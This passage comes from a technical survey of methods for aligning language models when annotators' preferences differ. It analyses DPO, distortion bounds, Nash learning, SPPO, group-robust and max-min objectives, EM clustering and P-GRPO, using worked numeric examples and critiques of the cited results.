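The last row uses the paper's own method, distributional preference learning, which predicts a range of possible scores for each response. A wide range indicates that hidden context matters. The cautious score is the value at the bottom 1 percent of the range, so a response scores badly if either kind of label counts strongly against it. Using this score halves the failure rate on jailbreaks but lowers helpfulness by two points, and it doesn't require knowing which criterion produced which label.

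### The average reward and why DPO misses it

A developer who serves everyone with one policy needs a rule for combining people's rewards. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) asked which rules give a definite ranking of responses. They divide people into types with different rewards, which correspond to annotator groups here. Choices determine each type's reward only up to a constant, so a sensible rule must rank the responses in the same order whatever the constants are. They prove that, under weak assumptions, only weighted averages (plus a constant) do this.

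One rule picks the response whose worst-off type does best. Suppose that, in the example, the majority's utilities for A and B are (3, 0) and the minority's are (0, 10). The worst-off type gets zero either way, so A and B tie. If we add 5 to both of the majority's utilities, the rule picks B, and if we add 5 to both of the minority's instead, it picks A. Neither change would affect anyone's choices, and B has the higher average utility in every case.

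Shirali and colleagues suggest weighting everyone equally, but note that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight. Even an equal average needs a common unit of utility. In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) object to adding up rewards because doubling one person's rewards can change the result without changing which policy that person would choose. The Bradley–Terry model supplies a unit by assuming that more consistent choices reflect stronger preferences, so a careful annotator with mild opinions can seem to care more than a careless one with strong opinions.

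DPO fails to learn the average reward because the data reflect an average of preference probabilities rather than of rewards. Let $u$ be a person's type and $\Delta_u$ that type's difference in reward between two responses. The data contain $\mathbb{E}_u[\sigma(\Delta_u)]$, but DPO would need $\sigma(\mathbb{E}_u[\Delta_u])$ to learn the average reward. In the example, these are 0.667 and 0.289. They are equal when everyone agrees and close when the reward differences are small.

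What DPO learns also depends on which responses appear in the dataset, even with unlimited data. Suppose there are two equally common types of people, and their rewards for three responses are (6, 1, 4) and (3, 9, 4). The second response has the highest average, 5. DPO also ranks it first if the third response makes up 2 percent of the responses in the data, but at 4 percent DPO ranks the first response highest. Shirali and colleagues looked for the same effect in 1,519 questions from Pew surveys, estimating rewards from the answers of people with different political leanings. Changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could change the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top option for 136.

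They also argue that DPO promotes mediocre responses. In their example, one third of people strongly prefer long summaries, one third strongly prefer short ones, and the rest slightly prefer a medium length. Medium summaries have the lowest average reward but the highest Borda count. The effect is tiny here. Medium summaries win just 50.3 percent of comparisons with either alternative, so at $\beta=0.1$ DPO would raise their odds against each by 14 percent. The larger problem is that DPO leaves all three lengths about as likely as they were under the reference policy, while maximizing the average reward would cut the odds of a medium summary by a factor of 28.

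### What labels from the same person add

Learning the average reward requires some information about who made which choice. Even two labels from each annotator help, because they show how often the same person makes the same choice twice. In the example, a person picks A over B in both of two separate comparisons 63.5 percent of the time. If everyone had the same mild preference, the figure would be $0.667^2$, or 44.5 percent. The difference shows that annotators disagree, which can't be detected with only one label from each.

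Shirali and colleagues use such pairs of labels to estimate how much $\Delta_u$ varies between people, and then correct DPO's predicted probability:

$$\mathbb{E}_u[\sigma(\Delta_u)]\approx\sigma(\bar\Delta)+\frac{\alpha}{2}\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,\text{Var}_u(\Delta_u).$$

Here $\bar\Delta$ is the average difference, which the policy's implicit rewards represent, and $\sigma''$ is the second derivative of the sigmoid. Theory gives $\alpha=1$, and DPO corresponds to $\alpha=0$. The approximation is poor when people disagree as strongly as in the example, where training from the reference policy would still favour A at $\alpha=1$ but would favour B at $\alpha=1.5$. This fits the paper's simulations, in which stronger corrections brought the policy closer to the best one.

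A DPO-style loss can learn the average reward exactly from much richer data, in which one person from each of $n$ equally common types labels every pair. If these people choose independently, the odds that they all pick A rather than all pick B are $e^{\sum_u\Delta_u} = e^{n\bar\Delta}$. Shirali and colleagues therefore ignore pairs on which people disagree and apply the loss $-\log\sigma(n\Delta)$ to the rest, where $\Delta$ is the gap in implicit reward as before.

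Ignoring the pairs on which annotators disagree can discard most of the data. With two equally common types, one preferring A by 3 and the other B by 10, the annotators agree on less than 5 percent of comparisons. Shirali and colleagues prove that when there are more than three types, no loss of this kind can learn from any of the disagreements and still find the right policy, even with unlimited data. Developers can avoid the trade-off by training a reward model for each type, averaging the rewards and relabelling the data before they run DPO. That uses all the labels but requires more training and storage, and developers have to know each annotator's type.

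In a test with Llama 3 8B and three simulated types of people, who preferred long, short or medium-length text, DPO's implicit rewards agreed with the average reward on 67.4 percent of test pairs. Training with the loss on unanimous pairs increased agreement to 71.7 percent. But the researchers resampled the simulated labels for each pair until all three types agreed, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of discarding pairs on which they disagree.

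### How much utility a method can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how bad the result can get. A method's distortion is the largest ratio, over all populations, of the highest average utility any allowed policy could achieve to the average utility of the policy the method produces. They scale utilities to lie between 0 and 1 and assume that a person prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\sigma(\kappa(u(y)-u(y')))$, so a larger $\kappa$ means more consistent choices.

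On this scale, the example has $\kappa=10$. The majority's utilities for A and B become (0.3, 0) and the minority's become (0, 1), so the average utility is 0.21 for A and 0.30 for B. Always choosing B therefore gives 1.43 times the average utility of always choosing A. This ratio can be much larger in other populations.

| Method | No limit on KL divergence | Limited KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
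| RLHF and DPO | between about $\kappa$ and the order of $\kappa^2$ | at least exponential in $\kappa$, sometimes unbounded |
| Nash learning | about $\kappa/2$ | about $\kappa/2$ |
| Best possible with one comparison per person | about $\kappa/2$ | about $\kappa/2$ |

These are approximations for large $\kappa$. The exact bound for Nash learning, which uses win rates instead of rewards, is $\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}$. If people pick a worthless response over a perfect one 1 percent of the time, $\kappa$ is 4.6 and the bound is 2.34. The guarantee for RLHF without a KL limit is the square of this bound, or 5.5.

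No method can do better than 2.34 in general, because some populations produce uninformative data. Suppose 19 percent of people value one special response at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 81 percent value it at 0 and everything else at 0.1. With $\kappa=4.6$, every pair of responses then splits the population almost exactly 50–50. The special response has 2.3 times the average utility of any other, but the comparisons don't identify it.

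The exponential result for RLHF has a different cause. In the proof, most comparisons involve a popular response that the reference policy almost never produces. The reward model fits those comparisons well but fits the rare ones badly. The KL limit then leaves the policy with two other responses, which the reward model has ranked in the wrong order. This requires a large mismatch between the dataset and the reference policy, and Gölz and colleagues leave open what happens when the two match. All these bounds are for the worst case, so they don't measure how much utility an ordinary training run loses.

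### Preferences that go in a circle

Pooled preferences can also fail to form any ranking. Suppose three voters rank three responses as follows:

| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three voters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A score that matched these majorities would need $r(A)>r(B)>r(C)>r(A)$, which is impossible. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts a tie for every pair, although each pair splits two to one. The cycle comes from adding up the votes, since each voter's own ranking is consistent.

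### Nash learning

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, drop the single score. They train a preference model that reads two responses and predicts the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. They then look for the policy that does best against its toughest opponent:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_\pi\min_{\pi'}P(\pi\succ\pi').$$

$P(\pi\succ\pi')$ is the probability that a person prefers a response from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. This probability defines a game between two policies, and $\pi^*$ is its Nash equilibrium, at which neither side can gain by changing its policy. Because the game is symmetric, $\pi^*$ wins at least half the time against every opponent. In the three-voter example, a policy that always answers A loses two thirds of its comparisons with one that always answers C. A policy that picks each response with probability one third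 wins exactly half its comparisons with any opponent.

Munos and colleagues argue that this equilibrium better reflects a diverse population. In their example, three types of people have preferences that form a cycle. If the types make up 30, 35 and 35 percent of the population, the equilibrium gives the three responses probabilities of 35, 35 and 30 percent. Maximising a fitted reward puts all the probability on one response, and a slight change in the mix of people can change which one. This comparison assumes RLHF without a KL penalty. With a uniform reference policy and $\beta=0.1$, RLHF would give probabilities of about 45, 23 and 32 percent.

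In practice Nash learning also uses a KL penalty, for both players. The equilibrium is then unique and satisfies

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{P(y\succ\pi^*\mid x)}{\beta}\Big).$$

This is the RLHF solution with the reward replaced by the probability that a response beats one of the policy's own. Since $\pi^*$ appears on both sides, developers have to approximate it iteratively.

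When preferences are cyclic, training each new policy to beat the last one can move the policy from A to C to B and back to A. Nash-MD, an algorithm by Munos and colleagues, instead trains against a logarithmic pool of the current policy and the reference policy. They prove that the latest policy then converges to the equilibrium, so developers don't need to store and average earlier ones. The proof assumes that each response's probability can be adjusted separately, which is not true of a language model.

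On Reddit summaries, with PaLM 2 as the judge, Munos and colleagues' best version of Nash learning beat an RLHF policy in 59.8 percent of comparisons. Pure self-play, in which the policy trains against itself, won 48.9 percent, and training against only the initial model won 14.8 percent. The researchers warn that these figures do not show that Nash learning is better than RLHF, because the two methods used different learned preference models and were not carefully tuned.

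### SPPO: a squared loss on win rates

Self-play preference optimization (SPPO) turns the idea into a loss that is about as simple as DPO's. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, start from a classic algorithm for solving games, which multiplies each response's probability by a factor that grows with its win rate:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z_t(x)}\,\pi_t(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(\eta\,P(y\succ\pi_t\mid x)\big).$$

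Here $t$ counts the rounds and $\eta$ sets the size of each step. Taking logarithms leaves the unknown $\log Z_t(x)$, which DPO would cancel by subtracting one response from another. SPPO replaces it with $\eta/2$, a good approximation for small steps because the policy's average win rate against itself is one half. Each response then has its own target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPPO}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}-\eta\big(\hat P(y\succ\pi_t\mid x)-\tfrac12\big)\Big)^2\Big].$$

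*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* prints this loss with only the last bracket squared, which would reward bad responses as much as good ones. In each round, the current policy generates several responses per prompt, and a preference model compares them to estimate the win rates $\hat P$. Responses that win more than half the time become more probable, and the others become less probable. Unlike DPO, this loss does not allow a winning response to lose probability just because a losing response loses it faster. GRPO with groups of two sampled responses also raises the chance of beating a recent policy, but it uses advantages instead of fixed targets.

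SPPO used 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts and a preference model, PairRM, with only 0.4 billion parameters. Its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 reached 28.5 percent starting from Mistral 7B Instruct and 38.8 percent starting from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Both models gained more than 11 points. SPPO also beat iterative versions of DPO and IPO on MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and a set of academic benchmarks.

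These results show that the loss works on models from 2024, but they are weak evidence about disagreement, because a single small model was used to represent everyone's preferences. *S-SPPO (2026)* adds that the win rates are poorly calibrated and adjusts them for how similar in meaning the two responses are. Theory and practice also differ, because the classic algorithm generally guarantees convergence only for the average of the policies from all rounds, while developers keep the last one.

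### Hard to beat, but not fair to everyone

A Nash policy doesn't use scores, so it can handle preference cycles, and it has the best possible worst-case bound on average utility. But its guarantee is about majorities. In the example with A and B, A wins 66.7 percent of comparisons, so without a KL penalty the Nash policy always answers A, as RLHF would. The 30 percent who strongly prefer B never get it. The same would happen if they made up 49 percent of the population, provided the majority chose as consistently as they do.

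The equilibrium mixes responses when preferences form a cycle, because a mixture is then harder to beat than any single response. This does not ensure that every annotator group is represented. If there are only two responses and a clear majority prefers one, there is no cycle, and the equilibrium gives the minority's response no probability.

The distortion bound does not protect the minority either, because it applies to the whole population's average. At $\kappa=10$ the bound is 5, and always answering A reduces average utility by a factor of only 1.43, yet the minority gets a utility of 0 when B would have given it 1. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) measured this gap by simulating one comparison per person from people's ratings of four coffees. Under Nash learning, the worst-served group had a distortion of 1.28. A method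 that could use each person's group memberships to tailor its choices reduced this to 1.08.

Maximising average utility would give everyone B in the example, leaving the other 70 percent with nothing they value. Gölz and colleagues therefore call high average utility necessary but not sufficient for aligning a model with a diverse population. A policy that always gives the same answer disappoints one side, and one that alternates between A and B disappoints each side part of the time.

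## Methods that tell annotator groups apart

No single answer suits people who want opposite things, but a policy with information about the user can answer them differently. Most methods that tell annotator groups apart need extra information about annotators, such as the group behind each comparison or which comparisons came from the same person. Some of these methods still produce one policy for everyone and use the information to protect whoever that policy serves worst.

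In the earlier example, 70 percent of people prefer response A to response B by 3 units of utility, and 30 percent prefer B to A by 10.

### Known groups: weighting the worst-served

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, assume that every comparison comes with the annotator group $g$ of the person who made it. They add the name of this group to the prompt and train one policy to minimise the largest of the annotator groups' DPO losses:

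$$\min_\theta\max_g\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta;\mathcal{D}_g)=\min_\theta\max_\alpha\sum_g\alpha_g\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta;\mathcal{D}_g).$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_g$ contains the comparisons from annotator group $g$, and the weights $\alpha_g$ are non-negative and sum to one. Training adjusts the weights and the policy in turn:

1. Draw a comparison at random and compute its DPO loss $\ell$.
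2. Multiply the weight of its annotator group by $e^{\eta N\ell/N_g}$, where $N_g$ of the $N$ comparisons come from that group and $\eta$ is a step size.
3. Rescale the weights so that they sum to one.
4. Update the policy with the DPO gradient multiplied by $\alpha_gN/N_g$.

Dividing by $N_g$ compensates for the algorithm drawing less often from small annotator groups. Ramesh and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss of the parameters averaged over $T$ steps approaches its minimum at a rate of $1/\sqrt T$. The proof requires a convex loss, which DPO has if developers train only the model's last layer.

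Because the prompt names the annotator group, the policy can learn a gap of 3 in favour of A for the majority and a gap of 10 in favour of B for the minority. The weights affect the result only when the policy cannot fit both gaps exactly because the groups compete for limited model capacity or training time. Without the name in the prompt, the policy would have only one gap for both groups, and the worst-case loss is lowest when that gap is zero. The odds of A against B would then stay as they were under the reference policy, whatever the size of the minority.

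A group can also have a high loss when the policy serves it well. At the exact fit, the majority still has a loss of 0.19 because its choices are less consistent, while the minority's loss is 0.0005. The algorithm would therefore keep moving weight to the majority. An annotator group that labelled at random would never have an average loss below 0.69 and could end up with nearly all the weight.

In simulations with two annotator groups and 300 comparisons, the robust versions of DPO and IPO had lower worst-case losses than the standard versions. They also beat a simpler correction that only compensates for unequal amounts of data. Ramesh and colleagues then trained Gemma 2B on data from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey answers from many countries. They used 309 to 712 questions each from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. For each question, they treated the country's most popular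 answer as preferred and a random other answer as rejected.

Over five runs, robust IPO improved the loss and accuracy for the worst-served country and narrowed the differences between countries. It gave the most weight to two countries on which the model was already weak before preference training. If the paper numbers the countries in the order it lists them, these were Egypt and Japan. Japan had the most data, so a shortage cannot explain its low accuracy.

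Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their method has little advantage when annotator groups are balanced and equally hard to learn, and that it can lower average performance. *TPO* (2026) notes that such objectives treat each annotator group's data distribution as fixed, so they do not model later changes in prompts or preferences. The survey experiment also kept only the most popular answer in each country as the winner, which removed all disagreement within a country.

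### Known individuals: MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, need to know which comparisons came from the same person, but not which annotator group that person belongs to. They find the annotator groups with a version of expectation–maximisation (EM), an algorithm that alternates between guessing who belongs together and refitting a model to each cluster. Each cluster $c$ has its own reward model $r_c$. The algorithm assigns person $h$, with comparisons $\mathcal{D}_h$, to the cluster that best predicts all their choices:

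$$c(h)=\arg\max_c\prod_{(x,y_w,y_l)\in\mathcal{D}_h}\sigma\big(r_c(x,y_w)-r_c(x,y_l)\big).$$

It then retrains each reward model on the people in its cluster and repeats both steps until they settle. Developers choose the number of clusters in advance. Afterwards, they train one policy for everyone on the objective

$$\max_\pi\Big\{\min_c\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r_c(x,y)]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big\}.$$

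In each round, training finds the cluster with the lowest average reward and makes a PPO update towards that cluster's reward.

Chakraborty and colleagues motivate the max-min policy with what they call an impossibility result, a lower bound on how far RLHF with a single reward falls short of the best policy for one annotator group. The bound rises as the group's preferences become more unusual and its share of the population shrinks. The max-min policy divides the shortfall differently among groups, but it still gives everyone the same distribution of responses, so it cannot match every group's own best policy either.

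Like any rule based on the worst-off group, this objective depends on the arbitrary constant in each cluster's reward. Without a KL penalty, the max-min policy in the example answers A 77 percent of the time, which gives both sides an average utility of 2.3. Adding 5 to both of the majority's utilities lowers that share to 38 percent. Developers could instead measure each cluster's reward relative to its average under the reference policy. The best policy in the example would then be the reference policy, because any change would leave one side worse off.

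The first experiment trained GPT-2 to write film reviews for simulated annotators, 80 percent of whom liked positive reviews and 20 percent short ones. RLHF with one reward produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. This case was easy because each group was almost indifferent to what the other wanted.

The second experiment used Tulu 2 7B, and GPT-4 simulated 60 annotators in two groups of equal size. After four rounds, the algorithm had clustered all of them correctly. The table gives win rates (%) against the original model, as judged by GPT-4, for three pairs of annotator groups. For the single reward model, the ratios compare the number of annotators from group A with the number from group B.

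| Method | Pair 1: A, B | Pair 2: A, B | Pair 3: A, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5, 60.0 | 54.5, 56.0 | 57.8, 55.6 |
| Single reward, 1:1 | 56.0, 52.0 | 53.7, 54.0 | 55.9, 52.6 |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 55.1, 45.1 | 54.0, 46.0 | 56.0, 45.0 |

At a ratio of 10:1, training with a single reward left the minority worse off than before. The reward model predicted only 42 percent of the minority's choices for the first pair, down from 70 percent at 1:1. But MaxMin-RLHF seems to have used evenly balanced data, so the middle row is the fairer comparison. In that row, it leads by 8 points for one annotator group and by 0.8 to 3 points for the other five. With only 50 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points.

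### Unknown groups: EM-style DPO

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization With Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, bring EM to DPO. Their method learns how common each type of person is and a policy for each type. A mixture of this kind usually starts from the probability that person $h$ belongs to type $c$, given their choices:

$$\gamma_{h,c}=\frac{w_c\prod_{\mathcal{D}_h}\sigma(\Delta_c)}{\sum_{c'}w_{c'}\prod_{\mathcal{D}_h}\sigma(\Delta_{c'})}.$$

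Here $w_c$ is the estimated share of type $c$ in the population, and $\Delta_c$ is the gap in implicit reward between the chosen and rejected response under that type's policy. EM then sets each $w_c$ to the average of $\gamma_{h,c}$ and trains each policy on the DPO loss, with every person's comparisons weighted by $\gamma_{h,c}$. With the true types in the example, someone who picks B once has a 90 percent probability of belonging to the minority, which rises to 99.5 percent if they pick B twice.

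EM must first find these types, though, and anonymous binary comparisons can't distinguish the mixed population in the example from a uniform one. Comparing more pairs doesn't solve the problem. Consider two populations, each split evenly between two rankings:

| Population | First half | Second half | Favourites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | C, B, A | half A, half C |
| 2 | B, A, C | C, A, B | half B, half C |

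In both populations, people split 50–50 on every pair of responses, but asking each person for a favourite among all three tells the populations apart. The published version of the paper is subtitled *The Necessity of Ternary Preferences*, and An and Du summarise its argument similarly, saying that binary labels mix up the signals from different subpopulations unless the data have some additional structure.

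Several binary choices from the same person can provide such structure. In population 1, people who prefer A to B also prefer B to C, while in population 2 they prefer C to B. This is why MaxMin-RLHF could recover its clusters from pairs. Comparisons of three responses do not always suffice either. Three types with Plackett–Luce preferences over three responses have eight unknown parameters, but the frequencies of the six possible rankings give only five independent values. The method then has to combine information from many prompts. Shirali and colleagues also object that EM adds considerable complexity, lacks guarantees and needs further assumptions to identify the types.

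People may split 50–50 without disagreeing, because they have no preference and the interface makes them choose. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) therefore asks whether disagreement in the data comes from lasting differences between people, forced choices or both, which is a more basic question than which types of annotator exist.

*RE-PO* (2025) instead uses EM to estimate how reliable each annotator is, assuming that disagreement is largely noise. On MultiPref, a dataset with 227 identified annotators, Llama 3 8B reached a length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 of 41.1 percent with RE-PO, compared with 36.7 percent with DPO. This gain is little evidence of how well the method serves annotators with minority preferences, because the benchmark uses one AI judge for everyone. RE-PO could rate an annotator who consistently chooses B in the example as unreliable and reduce that person's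 influence, whereas EM-style DPO is meant to give that person a separate policy.

### Beliefs and past choices as input

Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *No Preference Left Behind*, want repeated answers from one model to be as varied as the opinions of a population. In their method, Group Distributional Preference Optimization, the policy first states a belief $b$, such as "very bad job", and then writes a response that expresses it:

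$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_b\pi_\theta(b\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x,b).$$

The loss trains the two stages separately. With $p^*$ for the distribution of beliefs in the population and $\Delta_b$ for the usual gap in implicit reward with the belief added to the prompt, it is

$$\mathcal{L}=D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(b\mid x)\,\|\,p^*(b\mid x)\big)-\log\pi_\theta(b\mid x)-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta_b)\big].$$

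The first two terms train the policy on how common each belief is, and the last is the DPO loss for a given belief. Opposing labels no longer cancel out, because they belong to different beliefs.

Yao and colleagues tested this on synthetic dialogues based on GlobalOpinionQA. The table gives the Jensen–Shannon distance between Pythia 2.8B's belief distribution and that of each country's survey, where zero is a perfect match.

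| Country | SFT | DPO | Group Distributional Preference Optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.122 | 0.352 | 0.068 |
| Pakistan | 0.126 | 0.328 | 0.083 |
| South Africa | 0.137 | 0.386 | 0.087 |

DPO moved the model away from the survey results, and its reward gaps for the least common beliefs stayed negative. The new method also had the lowest distance with GPT-2 Large and on Amazon film reviews, where the belief is a star rating. Most of this improvement came from the calibration terms, which train the model directly on the distribution that the test measures, and the DPO term alone did little for calibration. The responses were less accurate than the beliefs. GPT-4o judged that only 57 to 59 percent of Pythia's responses expressed the belief the model had just stated.

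In the example, a calibrated policy answers A 70 percent of the time. This represents the population, but someone in the minority still gets the wrong answer in most conversations. The average utility is 2.37, compared with 2.1 for always answering A and 3.0 for always answering B. The method also requires data with explicitly stated beliefs and a separate model for each population.

Variational preference learning adapts to the individual user instead. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, use an encoder to infer a hidden variable $z$ that describes a person's preferences. The standard variational loss for such a model is

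$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid\mathcal{D}_h)}\Big[\sum_{\mathcal{D}_h}\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w,z)-r(x,y_l,z)\big)\Big]+D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z\mid\mathcal{D}_h)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The encoder $q$ infers $z$ from the person's past comparisons, and the reward model uses $z$ to predict their choices. The KL term keeps $z$ close to a fixed prior $p(z)$, which limits how far a few choices can move it. The model can represent people as differing by degrees, without sorting them into a fixed number of clusters.

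### P-GRPO: one scale per cluster

Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, change how GRPO normalises rewards. Their method, P-GRPO, was developed at Apple. It keeps a running mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$ of all past rewards for each cluster of users and uses them in place of the statistics of the sampled group. If $m$ and $s$ are the sampled group's own mean and standard deviation and $A_i$ is the ordinary GRPO advantage, the new advantage is

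$$\tilde A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu_c}{\sigma_c}=\frac{s}{\sigma_c}\,A_i+\frac{m-\mu_c}{\sigma_c}.$$

The first term rescales GRPO's advantage. The second term raises every advantage in a sampled group if the group does better than the cluster's past average, and lowers every advantage if the group does worse.

The main test used MovieLens, a dataset of film ratings. The model received a user's age, gender, occupation and recent films, then chose the next film from four options. The reward was 1 for the right film, plus 0.1 for the right format. The ten user clusters were based on demographic features, so the clusters reflect preferences only indirectly.

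Wang and colleagues report accuracies for Qwen3 8B of 65.77 percent with P-GRPO and 63.79 percent with GRPO in one place, but 75.66 and 71.90 percent in another. They do not explain the discrepancy. The table uses the second set. Its last column gives the difference in accuracy between the best- and worst-served clusters, in percentage points.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Difference between clusters |
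|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.9 | 12.5 |
| Stratified GRPO | 73.7 | 11.2 |
| Variational preference learning | 75.3 | 23.2 |
| P-GRPO, 1 cluster | 73.0 | 10.1 |
| P-GRPO, 10 clusters | 75.7 | 11.3 |
| P-GRPO, 20 clusters | 75.7 | 6.9 |
| P-GRPO, 25 clusters | 76.1 | 9.4 |
| P-GRPO, 50 clusters | 74.1 | 26.9 |

Stratified GRPO normalises within each cluster, but using only data from the current batch. P-GRPO with one cluster is close to REINFORCE++. With 50 clusters, some clusters probably had too little data for stable statistics. Variational preference learning was almost as accurate as P-GRPO, but its performance varied much more between clusters.

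In the other three tasks, models wrote song reviews in the style of seven invented personas, Goodreads book reviews with a given star rating, and descriptions of the next song a listener in the KGRec dataset would play. The table gives ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap with a reference text.

| Task and model | Group Distributional Preference Optimization | GRPO | P-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song reviews, Qwen3 8B | 0.566 | 0.608 | 0.627 |
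| Song reviews, Gemma 2B | 0.530 | 0.604 | 0.613 |
| Book reviews, Qwen3 8B | 0.499 | 0.608 | 0.614 |
| Book reviews, Gemma 2B | 0.401 | 0.553 | 0.553 |
| Next song, Qwen3 8B | 0.385 | 0.434 | 0.465 |
| Next song, Gemma 2B | 0.251 | 0.560 | 0.562 |

The comparison with Group Distributional Preference Optimization favours the two online methods, because their reward included ROUGE scores. P-GRPO's lead over GRPO is small in most rows. Two AI judges preferred its book reviews to GRPO's in 67 to 75 percent of comparisons, depending on the judge and the prompt, but its song descriptions in only 50 to 56 percent. MMLU scores, which measure general knowledge, changed by at most 0.6 points.

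### Does P-GRPO work for the stated reason?

Wang and colleagues argue that GRPO mixes the rewards of different users and so favours the majority. But in their algorithm, each sampled group contains responses for a single user and prompt, so GRPO never compares responses for different users. Subtracting the group's mean reward also already adjusts for users who are hard to please.

Replacing that mean with the cluster's mean hardly changes the expected update. For any constant $b$,

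$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[b\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=b\,\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=0,$$

because the probabilities always sum to one. A constant baseline affects only the noise in the updates. The sampled group's mean isn't quite constant, so GRPO's average update shrinks by the factor of $(K-1)/K$ described earlier. On average, the second term in P-GRPO's formula does no more than restore this small loss.

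One exception is that P-GRPO keeps GRPO's division by response length, so the second term favours shorter responses when it is positive and longer ones when it is negative. This should matter little on MovieLens, where the answer is a single letter in a fixed format.

The lasting difference is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation for each prompt, while P-GRPO divides by the standard deviation for the whole cluster, $\sigma_c$. Within a cluster, P-GRPO therefore resembles Dr. GRPO with a step size specific to that cluster. Wang and colleagues claim that this evens out the influence of clusters with different success rates. In their example, three clusters have success rates of 90, 10 and 50 percent, and GRPO's advantages have average sizes of 0.6, 0.6 and 1. But if every prompt in a cluster has the same success rate, $\sigma_c$ equals the standard deviation for each prompt, and P-GRPO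 gives the same three values.

P-GRPO can even increase the imbalance in weight between clusters if success rates vary among the prompts within a cluster. Suppose half of one cluster's prompts have a success rate of 90 percent and the other half 10 percent, while every prompt in a second cluster has a rate of 50 percent. Each prompt in the first cluster then has 60 percent as much weight as one in the second under GRPO, but only 36 percent as much under P-GRPO.

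The divisors on MovieLens were probably also too similar to explain much. For clusters with accuracies of 70 and 81 percent, about as far apart as the best and worst in the table, the standard deviations are 0.46 and 0.39. Such a small change in step size seems unlikely to make ten clusters 2.7 points more accurate than one.

Wang and colleagues have evidence that the clusters matter. When they replaced 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent of the cluster labels with random ones, accuracy fell from 75.7 percent to 75.2, 74.3, 73.9 and 72.0. P-GRPO with entirely random labels should behave almost like P-GRPO with one cluster, but the two differ by a percentage point. The reported significance test ($p=0.009$ against GRPO) covers variation between test questions but not between training runs. Testing a version that subtracts the sampled group's mean and divides by the cluster's standard deviation would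 show whether the divisor is responsible.

### What users get, and what happens when labels are wrong

The methods differ in what they deliver as much as in the data they need.

| Method | Information needed about annotators or users | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Group Robust Preference Optimization | annotator group | one model, with answers for the annotator group named in the prompt |
| MaxMin-RLHF | which comparisons share an annotator | one compromise policy for everyone |
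| EM-style DPO | linked or three-way comparisons | one policy per type |
| Group Distributional Preference Optimization | belief behind each response | a mix of answers that mirrors the population |
| Variational preference learning | past comparisons | answers adapted to each user |
| P-GRPO | profile and cluster | answers adapted to the profile in the prompt |

If developers know each user's annotator group when the model answers, a policy conditioned on the group, or a separate policy for each group, can give the majority A and the minority B. The average utility in the example is then 5.1, compared with 3.0 from always answering B. MaxMin-RLHF is more useful when everyone has to receive the same policy, for example because users are anonymous.

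Wrong labels harm small annotator groups most. Suppose 20 percent of annotators in the example are mislabelled. Then 37 percent of those labelled as the minority belong to the majority, while only 10 percent of those labelled as the majority belong to the minority. A policy conditioned on the label would learn a gap of only 0.6 in favour of B for the minority, instead of 10. If more than about 32 percent of labels were wrong, it would favour A for both groups. Group Distributional Preference Optimization would get the proportions wrong, raising B's share from 30 to 38 percent at an error rate of 20 percent.

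P-GRPO is less sensitive to errors in the group labels because it uses them only for normalisation and keeps the user's profile in the prompt. Methods that protect the worst-served group are more sensitive, because a badly labelled group has contradictory preferences and a high loss, and these methods give more weight to groups with high loss.

Labels can also be wrong when the model is in use. Giving A to someone in the minority lowers their utility by 10 units, and giving B to someone in the majority lowers theirs by 3. To maximise average utility, the model should therefore answer B whenever the user has more than a 23 percent chance of belonging to the minority. A method that picks the user's most likely type would answer A until that chance reached 50 percent.

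## Offline and online methods compared

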